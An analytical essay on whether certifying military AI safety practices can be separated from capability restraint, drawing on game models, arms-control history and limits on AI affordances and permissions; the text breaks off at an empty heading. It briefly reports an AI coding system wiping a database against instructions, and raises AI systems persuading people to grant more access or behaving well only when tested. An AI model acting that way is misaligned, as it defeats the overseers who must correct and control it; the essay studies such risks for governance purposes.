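# Whether loss-of-control safety for advanced AI can be separated from capability restraint

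## What does it mean to certify safety but not restraint?

Governments that worry about each other's military artificial intelligence (AI) can ask for two kinds of assurance. One is capability restraint, which means deliberately limiting or slowing the development or use of AI capability. The other is safety practice, which means any measure that a developer or a military takes to lower the chance or the harm of losing control of an AI system. An international body could in principle certify safety practices and leave each country free to build AI as capable as it likes. This is attractive because states have strong reasons to lie about restraint and, supposedly, few reasons to lie about safety. That reasoning only works if safety practice and restraint are different things, which is not obvious for the measures that people propose against loss of control, such as limits on autonomy, withheld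 tools and delayed deployment.

### A certificate for a country that admits no inspectors

Suppose an international agency must reassure states about one another's military AI. No major power will let foreign inspectors examine its models, because states, as an article in War on the Rocks observes, are unwilling to be transparent about sensitive military and intelligence tools. So the agency instead asks whether each country has its own oversight office, with written rules, access to the military's programmes and the authority to halt a system, and it certifies that office's work.

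The case is hypothetical, but *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar scheme for civilian AI. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions instead of firms or projects. National regulators would apply the agreed standards and deal with the companies, which should reassure leading states that fear losing their laboratories' secrets to a foreign monitor. The design borrows from the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. To enforce the standards, member states would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold specialised chips. Trager and colleagues left out military AI because they expected slower progress there, though they thought civilian governance might serve as a testing ground for it. An import ban would have little effect on a military, which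 does not sell its models abroad, so a military version of the scheme would have to rely more on honest reporting.

The agency still has to decide what its certificate covers. It could cover how the country handles its AI, such as who tests a system before use, who approves an attack, and who can switch the system off. This would be a safety certificate, a formal finding by a national or international body that a developer or military follows the required safety practices. Or it could cover how capable the AI may become, for instance through a ceiling on the computing power used in training. The agency would then be vouching for a restraint declaration, a state's statement to others that it is keeping its AI capability below some limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that existing ideas for regulating military AI range from design standards for safety to bans.

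Handling is much easier to agree on. The head of the United Nations' disarmament research institute told an audience in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now, but that countries broadly accepted the need for human control over the use of force, the South China Morning Post reported. In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents went a little further. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the two had agreed to allow no major military operation without human involvement, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" between them. That is the American account, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

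The line between safety and restraint that Bessent's remark takes for granted looks less clear in light of an older distinction from diplomacy. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps by which rivals reduce mistrust. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2024) divides them into additive measures, in which states adopt new protocols or behaviours, and restrictive measures, in which states limit behaviours or capabilities. Although a safety certificate sounds additive, a rule that no AI may start a major operation without a person is restrictive by this definition, whatever its purpose, because it removes an option from the military that accepts it.

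### What counts as losing control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This is close to the wording in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, uses a narrower definition, reserving the term for systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader one, which includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation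 RAND, defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and urges governments to agree on a shared definition.

The differences would matter to the agency because two governments could agree to the same wording with different events in mind. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the European wording covers that incident, but the International AI Safety Report's wording does not, because the users regained control easily. In American defence documents, "loss of control" can also refer to an enemy seizing a weapon, to stolen information or to a mishap in air combat.

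Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios of lost control in 130 works and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They then distinguished three degrees of events by severity and by how hard the events are to stop. A deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain, like the wiped database. Its damage stays below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. One example is an AI system that escalates a military conflict until both sides are bombing each other. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, and the main case is human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None was a deviation, which is partly why the researchers do not count deviations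 as loss of control.

Economic damage is a rough measure, as they concede, and 12 scenarios are better evidence of what people have written than of what will happen. The degrees are still useful for certification because they show why one state should care how another manages its AI systems. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a cyber operation could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge the other government's role, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). A strict loss of control could begin in one country and reach all the others.

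### Safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint

The vocabulary for separating safety from restraint comes largely from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says the safe development of advanced AI depends on three factors. Safety progress is "our ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely". Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the risk of a given step in development. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

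In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith shows how the factors fit together by placing AI systems on a single line according to their power. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, restraint keeps the frontier from passing it, and risk evaluation is how the developer finds out where the two are. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers melt the slime with a heat lamp (safety progress), find it with a weak torch (risk evaluation), and must be able to stand still until a patch has gone (restraint).

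In this picture, the agency certifies that the explorers have a lamp and use it, without asking how far into the cave they mean to go. That division is hard to apply because of how the essay measures power. Carlsmith counts as "AI capability" both what a system can do and its affordances, meaning its resources or opportunities to act, such as internet access or a link to a weapon. But the essay also lists restricting an AI's options for misbehaving as an example of safety progress. Cutting a model's link to a weapon therefore makes it safer to use and also lowers its capability as the essay defines it. The essay presents the picture as a toy model and says openly that it leaves out the difference between development and deployment, so this overlap is not a blunder. Still, the agency cannot use the three factors alone to decide whether a measure counts as safety or restraint.

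Restraint can allow development to continue under conditions. The restraint regimes Carlsmith finds most reasonable let development proceed in stages, with each new stage approved once it meets a safety standard. A country that could not yet meet the standard would have to wait. An agency that issued certificates on those terms might sincerely say that it certifies safety, but the country would still experience this as a limit on capability.

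### The argument that the motive to lie returns

The case against separating the two runs as follows.

1. Restraint is costly. A state that keeps its AI below some limit gives up capability it could have had.
2. Other states' belief in that restraint is valuable, because rivals who think a state is going slowly have less reason to hurry themselves.
3. On these two counts alone, a state does best when others believe in a restraint that it does not practise. Its restraint declarations are weak evidence unless somebody can check them.
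4. Safety certificates offer a way around this. A state wants to keep control of its own weapons whatever its rivals do, so it would follow good safety practices anyway and could report them truthfully.
5. But a practice may lower the risk of losing control precisely by making the AI do less or arrive later. A state that follows such a practice pays the cost of restraint.
6. Other states' belief that it follows the practice is valuable as well, since the certificate exists to reassure them.
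7. So if effective safety practice is itself restraint, the motive to misreport returns, and a safety certificate deserves no more trust than a restraint declaration.

Carlsmith lists secret violation by signatories among the main worries about any international agreement on restraint, and Shoker and colleagues warn that without testing, states could bluff by overstating or understating their AI capabilities. A declaration of restraint is hard to check because it asserts that no stronger model exists anywhere in the country. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings about this kind of problem from nuclear arms control, starting with the test-ban talks of 1963.

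The claim that a state would follow safety practices anyway matters more. A state may want control of its weapons without being willing to give up what that control requires. The strength of its motive to misreport depends on how much it must give up to follow a practice, compared with the safety it expects to gain. The claim that practices work by restraining capability is instead about how particular measures affect particular systems, so analyzing the meaning of "safety" can't settle it.

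Changing the definition of restraint doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't change a government's incentives. Carlsmith's definition covers only the development of capability, so it excludes a general's decision to keep a finished model away from the missile launchers. The broader definition counts that decision as restraint because it also covers use. Under either definition, if the general's government believes that connecting the model would win battles, it has something to gain from connecting it secretly and reporting that it hasn't.

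### Three ways a practice can restrain

A safety practice can leave the state with a weaker model. If developers remove dangerous material from the training data, or train a system to refuse certain tasks, the model may be worse at some of the work the military wanted from it, and every copy will have the same weakness.

Other practices leave the model's capabilities intact but limit what it can do in use. They withhold affordances or narrow the system's permissions, which are its authorisations to use an affordance with or without human approval. A targeting model that has to wait for an officer's approval is as skilled as before, but it fires later. Commanders could lift such a limit within minutes in a crisis, so a rival would be unwise to lower its estimate of the country's strength much because of it.

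A safety practice can also slow the growth of capability. Suppose a rule keeps every new model from helping to build its successor for some weeks. The rule doesn't make any model weaker or limit what it does once it enters service. But the state gets each model later, and where AI speeds up AI research, the delays may compound. An inspector could examine any single system and find no sign of this slowdown.

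One safety measure can restrain AI capability in several ways. If a person must approve each experiment that an AI research agent runs, the agent does less in practice, and the next generation of models probably takes longer to arrive. The agency would need to assess each kind of restraint separately, because a practice may have no effect on one and a large effect on another.

The agency would also need to know what its critics mean when they call safety and restraint inseparable. They might mean that every safety practice restrains capability, which a single practice that lowered risk without reducing capability would refute. Or they might mean only that every effective practice restrains capability. This claim is harder to test, because people must first agree on what a practice has to be effective against. A good backup, for example, makes a wiped database easy to recover from but does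 nothing about a system that resists removal. If this second claim is true, the agency could collect honest reports only on practices that protect hardly anyone.

The weakest reading is that some effective safety practices restrain capability and others do not. The agency would then have to work out which ones do before it drafted the certificate, with advice from governments that have their own reasons for wanting particular practices included or excluded.

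## When does a state have a reason to misreport its safety practice?

A government may want a practice left out of the certificate, or it may falsely claim to follow one. A small model shows when the false claim would benefit the government. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let v be the value a state places on the capability it gives up by following a safety practice, and let s be the safety benefit it expects for itself. The state's net loss from the practice is v − s. Let R be what the state gains from holding a certificate, for instance because its rivals then hurry less. Let q be the chance that somebody detects a false certificate, and let F be the penalty for detection, on top of the loss of R.

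A state that complies honestly gets R + s − v. A state with a false certificate keeps its capability and goes without the safety benefit. It enjoys R if nobody notices and pays F if somebody does, so on average it gets (1 − q)R − qF. Honesty pays at least as well as lying when

q(R + F) ≥ v − s.

The left side is a state's expected loss from being caught if it misreports, and the right side is what it gives up by reporting honestly. The table shows three cases, all with R = 20 and F = 40.

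| Case | v | s | Honest compliance pays | A lie that nobody checks pays | Detection needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap practice, valued by the military | 10 | 12 | 22 | 20 | none |
| Costly practice | 30 | 12 | 2 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Cheap practice, sceptical military | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 0.13 |

In the first case, the state would follow the practice even without a certificate, because it gains 12 and gives up only 10. Supporters of safety certificates have this case in mind. In the second case, an honest state loses 18 on balance. A liar who gets caught loses 60, so inspectors have to catch at least three liars in ten to make honesty as good a choice as lying.

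The sceptical military faces the same practice as in the first case, but its generals think loss of control is unlikely. They therefore value the protection at only 2, which gives them a motive to lie. Nobody can tell from the technology alone which practices states will report honestly, because that depends partly on what a government believes about the risk, and its rivals can't observe those beliefs directly.

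The state can also refuse the certificate openly, for a payoff of 0. If v rose to 35 in the costly case, honest compliance would yield −3, so no amount of inspection would make the state comply. Good inspection would only lead it to refuse openly instead of lying, but other governments would at least know that it was not complying.

### How much detection is enough?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a fuller game in which two countries agree to pause frontier AI development. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other keeps pausing, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it starts racing again and the cheat gets only 1.0. Undetected cheating therefore yields 0.7 more than cooperation, but detection lowers the cheat's payoff by 2.2, so a detection chance of about 32 per cent removes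 the expected gain from cheating.

The payoffs are assumptions, so the closeness to 0.3 is a coincidence. Still, both calculations show that detection can deter a government that weighs the risks, even when detection is far from certain. It gives less protection against a government that miscalculates, because at Gan's threshold a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time.

Detection also has to come early enough for a response. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so cheating takes less time to succeed the later it starts. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it began two years later. Monitoring must therefore become more intensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

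The penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. In the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers caught ignoring safety precautions lose their benefit from the market but face no further penalty. In the small model, this would mean setting F to zero, which would raise the detection chance needed to deter misreporting of the costly practice from 0.3 to 0.9.

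It isn't obvious who would impose a heavier penalty on a great power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is a public promise, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. They also point out that an aggressive government could make the promise and break it once it had a decisive advantage. The penalty may no longer deter a state that expects to win outright.

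Certification makes misreporting easier to deter because an honest state gets a certificate too. The threat of detection therefore has to outweigh only the net cost of the practice. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which studies audits of the reasons one party gives another, derives a condition much like the one above, but in its setting a party gains only by getting a forbidden action approved, so the threat has to outweigh the whole gain from approval.

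### Benefits that go to other countries

Only the safety a state expects for itself counts in s. Since a loss of control in one country can harm others, some of the benefit of a military's precautions goes to foreigners. A government that cares mainly about its own citizens will leave that benefit out of its calculation.

The costly practice in the table could be a case of this kind. Suppose three countries each consider a precaution that costs 30 and is worth 12 to the country taking it and 12 to each of the others. If all three took the precaution, each would receive 36 and give up 30, for a net gain of 6. But each country's own precaution brings it only 12, so a country that skipped it while the other two complied would gain 24.

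*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to three competing AI companies. Each company counts only its share of the danger that its speed adds, and going faster improves its own chance of winning. In the paper's scenario, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to serve all three.

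The scenario also allows a rough comparison of safety effort and restraint. The chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 75 per cent. It would fall to about 54 per cent if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research instead of a twentieth, or to about 4 per cent under the common rule on speed. These figures come from an invented scenario and depend a good deal on Gan's assumption that safety knowledge builds up largely with time, so that five times as much computing power speeds up the learning by only about 60 per cent. Someone who thinks more money and computing power can greatly speed up safety research would expect a much smaller gap between the two policies.

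A shared danger can still give a state a large s, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the state's own citizens. A government that took this possibility seriously might need no other reason to be careful.

### When rivals take the same precautions

A capability's value to a military depends on what its rivals have. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If the multiple is one and both countries give up 10 units of capability for safety, neither becomes less secure, but a country that gives up 10 units alone loses 10 units of security.

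This explains why governments prefer joint precautions, but it doesn't by itself remove the reason to lie. By the same formula, a country that secretly keeps its 10 units gains 10 whatever its rival does. v shrinks only if capability is worth more to a country that is falling behind than to one that is level. Suppose that, in the case where v is 30, 20 of those units reflect the fear of facing a rival that takes no precautions. Once the rival takes them, v falls to 10. With s at 12, the country then does better by being honest, even without inspection. A government that wanted superiority, and not just safety from attack, would still put v close to 30.

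Some historical evidence suggests that compliance depends on what the other side does. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always did too in response. The paper also argues that states resist limits on the weapons they value most. Governments have largely given up chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons are far more terrible, because they are also much more useful.

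In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This pattern fits a v that rises when a competitor pulls ahead, though defence ministries may behave differently from volunteers in a game.

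A state's v is lower when it believes its rivals comply, and that belief may rest on their certificates. Honest certificates can therefore support one another. If one certificate were found to be false, v could rise for every other state, including those that reported truthfully.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the AI race this way because any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. That risk is real, but it doesn't show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. For that, a country would also have to prefer racing when it knew that its rival was going slowly.

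Carlsmith gives an example with two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One country estimates that if it builds the system first, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, and if humanity survives, it leads the world. If its rival builds the system first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and if humanity survives, the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and the political outcome is somewhere between those two.

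A country that expects its rival to rush has a strong reason to rush too, since finishing first both lowers the risk of extinction and leads to a better outcome if humanity survives. Against a slow rival, however, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so the country may prefer to go slowly even without a treaty. This is a stag hunt, a situation in which each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

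Carlsmith's example can also turn into a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how much the country wants to lead. Suppose it values a world that it leads at 100 and extinction at zero. Against a slow rival, rushing is then worth 50, while going slowly is worth 90 per cent of the value it places on the in-between outcome. The country therefore has a reason to rush if it values that outcome at less than about 56. At 50, for example, going slowly is worth only 45. Two governments could agree on every estimate of the risk and still behave differently because they value the in-between outcome differently.

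In a stag hunt, neither government wants to cheat a partner it trusts, so the certificate mainly has to show each that the other is going slowly. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government wants to cheat even a partner it trusts, so detection and penalties have to deter cheating. Carlsmith warns that the real situation may be worse than either game, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger would rush whatever its rival did and wouldn't even want a general slowdown.

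Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from premises that hawks tend to accept. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risks of both great-power war and loss of control. States that put survival first should therefore see the situation as a problem of trust and prefer to cooperate.

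### What the race models assume

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, each of which can skimp on safety to finish sooner. In the model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that enmity measures how much a team dislikes a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At maximum enmity, a team considers the two equally bad, so it has nothing to lose by risking everyone's safety if doing so improves its chance of winning.

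In later models, the outcome depends on how dangerous the states believe racing to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be terrible enough, both pause. If they fear a rival's victory more, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In an intermediate case, each would pause if it trusted the other. In another, the leader pauses and the state behind it sees a chance to overtake.

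Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two companies that can change speed at any time. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome in their main analysis. At moderate levels, both racing and pacing are stable, and at high levels, racing is no longer stable. A believable certificate could do the most good in the moderate range, which resembles Carlsmith's stag hunt.

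*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the opposite extreme, in which a state that sees coming second as an infinite loss removes safeguards to gain speed. In the small model, v would then be infinite, and no finite penalty would deter misreporting, even if inspectors caught every lie.

These models are built on the assumption that safety practice is restraint, so they shouldn't be cited as evidence for it. Roussel and colleagues call safety "a tax on capability", and the older modellers stipulated that a team gains speed by cutting precautions. The models show what governments would do if safety slowed them down, but can't show whether it does. If a practice didn't reduce speed or capability, a race would give nobody a reason to drop it or lie about it.

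### Two different lies

A state can overstate its safety practice by reporting that an officer approves every strike when the targeting system fires by itself. In a milder version, an officer might approve every strike without looking, so that the approval records are accurate but suggest protection that is missing. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, foresee companies placing a human "veneer" over an AI system to escape the European Union's AI Act, even though people tend to rely too much on the AI's advice and the risk remains.

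A state can also understate its capability. Many safety rules would apply only to systems above some level of capability or computing power, since weaker systems don't need the same safeguards. If a state reports that its best model is weaker than it is, it can truthfully say that it follows every practice required for the model it described. It can then be certified as compliant while keeping the more capable model and skipping the safeguards that model requires.

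The two lies have the same payoffs in the small model, but their chances of detection may be very different. Suppose inspectors would discover a missing practice half the time but an understated model only one time in ten. In the costly case, the state's average payoff would be −10 from overstating its practice, 2 from complying honestly, and 14 from understating its capability, so it would understate its capability. A certificate is therefore only as trustworthy as the weaker of the two checks. Restraint declarations were hard to believe because it is difficult to check that no stronger model exists, and certificates have the same problem.

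States may not need to lie if they can exploit the way a rule is written. Yew and colleagues recall that Chrysler designed a car in 2001 to count as a light truck, which faced easier environmental rules in the United States. Because imported light trucks were taxed, the company brought the vehicles in as passenger cars and then took out the rear seats. Training thresholds could be avoided in similar ways. Daley notes that a developer could spread one training run across several firms or countries, and that better algorithms could let a run below the limit produce the capability the limit was meant to prevent.

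Hidden capability also makes cooperation harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies whose internal models become visible to others only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to abandon a slower pace.

But openness about capability is also risky. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they learn that they are close. An agency that published capability levels to prevent understatement and calm a race could therefore intensify it if the rivals are close.

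### Monitoring that reveals too much

More inspection is the obvious answer to both lies, but states often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this refusal in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. For an arms agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that the other side could use the information to win a war or an arms race. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

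In the small model, the state is only 2 better off honestly certifying the costly practice than refusing inspection. If inspections exposed secrets worth more than 2 to the state, it would refuse them even if it meant to comply. Refusing inspection is therefore poor evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States mistook Iraq's obstruction of inspectors for such evidence before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors at presidential palaces and at the security office that protected Saddam Hussein. The same office had hidden the weapons programmes, so the inspectors had good reason to visit it. Saddam feared that what they learned there would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

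Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies could count them in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem for medium-range missiles. They dropped the idea of "anytime, anywhere" inspections and used a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

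Military AI looks more like the armies than the warships. Daley points out that a data centre may serve permitted research, commercial products and secret military work at once. An inspector checking a training run could learn how fast the country can mobilise its computers and where its bottlenecks are. Checking a safety practice might reveal just as much, since records proving that an officer approved each strike would also show how quickly the system can strike.

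How much uncertainty to accept is then a political choice. In the test-ban talks of 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, but neither side based its number on seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection. Negotiators could narrow what a safety certificate covers in the same way, keeping the practices that outsiders can check or that states would follow anyway and dropping the burdensome ones.

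## Do limits on autonomy, tools and permissions reduce what an AI can do?

Many of the practices that a safety certificate could cover are limits on what an AI system can reach and what it may do without approval. A model with no connection to a weapon can't fire it, however badly the model malfunctions. Unlike delays before use, these limits apply to a model already in service. They may leave the system just as useful to a military or remove most of the reason for having it, depending mainly on the intended task.

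### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research grade loss-of-control events by severity and propose a procedure for making them less likely. The procedure addresses a system's surroundings rather than what the model is able or inclined to do. Deployers can change the surroundings today, whereas starting with dangerous abilities, the more natural approach, would mean waiting for researchers to agree on which abilities those are and how strong they must be before people risk losing control.

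The procedure begins with the deployment context, meaning the system's purpose and the environment where it works. A system that only transcribes old documents for a military is much less dangerous than one that helps choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there could do severe harm and could spread before people could respond. Their examples are the military, critical infrastructure and AI research. The deployer has to trace how a failure might reach connected systems, and may decide not to deploy. Stix and colleagues would refuse to give AI direct control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits.

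Next, the deployer checks whether the task needs each affordance and removes those it doesn't need. The deployer then lists everything the system could do with the remaining affordances, including things nobody intended. For example, a system that can open cloud accounts can give itself more computing power.

Permissions then narrow the affordances that remain. For example, a system might be allowed to read posts on a social media site but not publish any. The guiding rule is least privilege, a computer security principle from the 1970s that means granting only what the task needs. Some permissions allow more than they seem to. A system that may run any code it writes can act without its overseer knowing, so in practice it is unsupervised. Stix and colleagues also warn that a more advanced system might persuade people to grant it more access. They advise deployers to repeat the review at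 set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

They present these steps as practical and free of expensive engineering, but concede that the limits make a system less useful. Both can be true because switching off an internet connection, for example, takes almost no effort but may prevent the system from doing valuable work. Only that lost work matters when asking whether the limits restrain capability.

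### A targeting assistant, one affordance at a time

Suppose an army wants an AI system that watches drone video and shows officers where the enemy's rocket launchers are. The table lists what the army might connect the system to.

| Affordance | What it adds | What the army loses by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video | The system can find launchers | The whole service |
| Map of friendly troops, hospitals and other protected sites | The system can discard mistaken or unlawful targets | Accuracy, unless officers check every sighting against the map themselves |
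| Open internet | News, public posts and software downloads | Little, if the army copies in the software and maps it needs |
| Control of the drones' cameras and routes | The system can take a second look at a doubtful object | A few minutes per sighting, while an operator moves the drone |
| Messages to artillery units | Targets reach the guns without a person relaying them | Some time, and more work for staff |
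| Link to the weapons | The system can fire by itself | Nothing if its task is to report launchers; the fastest strikes if its task is to destroy them |

Removing a tool or permission doesn't always make a system safer. Without a map of protected sites, an army's AI assistant would be more likely to recommend shelling a hospital. But the army can remove the assistant's internet connection, which closes off many ways for it to do harm, and lose very little usefulness. Control of drones is an intermediate case. The army could let the assistant steer them only within an agreed area, which would preserve most of the time savings of full control and keep the drones away from a border.

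The link to the weapons is a harder case because whether the system needs it depends on the task. The system does not need the link to report launchers, so least privilege forbids it, but it may well need the link if the army wants launchers destroyed before they can move, and least privilege would then allow it. Since least privilege by definition permits the access a task requires, following it does not reduce the system's ability to do a task that has already been set. The army gives up capability earlier, when it chooses a less ambitious task.

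This is a problem for an agency that wants to certify safety without limiting capability. A military could follow least privilege and still field a weapon that picks its own targets and fires without human approval. To rule that out, the agency would have to decide which tasks a military may give to AI, which is a restraint on use.

### Deriving limits from a system's mistakes

Stix and colleagues list as an open question which affordances and permissions high-stakes uses need. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) suggests answering it by starting from the errors a system makes on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Matteo Pistillo also worked on the framework by Stix and colleagues.

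In this method, a defence or intelligence agency first tests the system on questions that resemble its real work. It then works out what access and authority the system would need to act on the wrong answers that occur too often to be chance. Finally, it removes any access or authority that the system would need to act on those wrong answers but not on the right one.

Pistillo and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question. An analyst uploads 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and only some lines carry a classification marking. A second analyst, cleared only for secret material, asks the system for a summary. The system could label every unmarked line top secret without telling anyone, which would classify too much. If it labeled those lines unclassified or left them unmarked, and used them in the summary, it might leak top-secret material. In the correct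 answer, the system proposes a marking for each unmarked line, leaves those lines out of the summary, tells the analyst what it has done and asks a trained person to review the proposed markings.

The researchers then list four affordances and ten permissions that the wrong answers would plausibly use. Two of the permissions, editing the notes to add markings and writing summaries from unmarked lines, are unnecessary for the correct answer. Removing them blocks all three wrong answers but still allows the correct one, as long as the agency can enforce the limits.

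The paper is a proposal without a dataset or test results. It doesn't measure how often any model chooses the wrong answers, or how much harm the limits would prevent. It argues that some limits need not reduce what an AI can do, and its example partly supports this, because the system keeps every permission it needs to do the job properly.

But "properly" already includes a delay, because the secret-cleared analyst gets an incomplete summary until a person has reviewed the unmarked lines. The imagined agency uses AI to process a growing volume of records, yet under the correct answer the unmarked material can be used only as fast as human reviewers get through it. Few people would object to that where the alternative is leaking secrets. On a battlefield, officers might disagree about whether "wait for a person" is the correct answer, and the method can't resolve that disagreement. It identifies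 limits that don't make the AI perform worse, judged against an answer that somebody has already approved.

It also depends on the system making its mistakes during the test. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks can be unrealistic and that a model may recognise when it is being tested. If a system behaved well in tests but badly in service, there would be no wrong answers to work back from. This is one of the cases that people worried about loss of control fear most.

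### How much difference does the set-up make?

Recent scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software around a model can affect its performance. The test is a set of puzzle games without stated rules or goals, so a player has to explore and remember what happened. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own harness. The 37-point gap is large, but Constantin's title overstates the harness's role, since the model earned well over half the marks without OpenAI's harness.

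The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, again only with a special set-up (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3 per cent with the standard set-up, according to figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

A small change in set-up can greatly improve a model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which turning on two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without any change to the model itself. One setting let the model retain its earlier reasoning. The other, called compaction, condensed a long history so that the model could keep going. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with both settings on.

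These results mean that nobody can judge a military AI system's capabilities from the model alone. They also suggest that a state could easily understate its capability by testing its best model in a poor set-up and truthfully reporting the low score.

These results are weaker evidence of how much safety limits reduce what an AI can do. OpenAI's two settings improved the model's memory, which no safety rule had restricted. Memory may not count as an affordance in Apollo's sense, since Stix and colleagues treat the databases from which a system retrieves information as part of the system. Puzzle games also reward memory more than many military tasks do. An army's targeting assistant might work just as well without internet access but would be useless without drone video, so a gap of 30 or 40 points on a game is little help in predicting the effect of either restriction.

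### What does it cost to ask a person?

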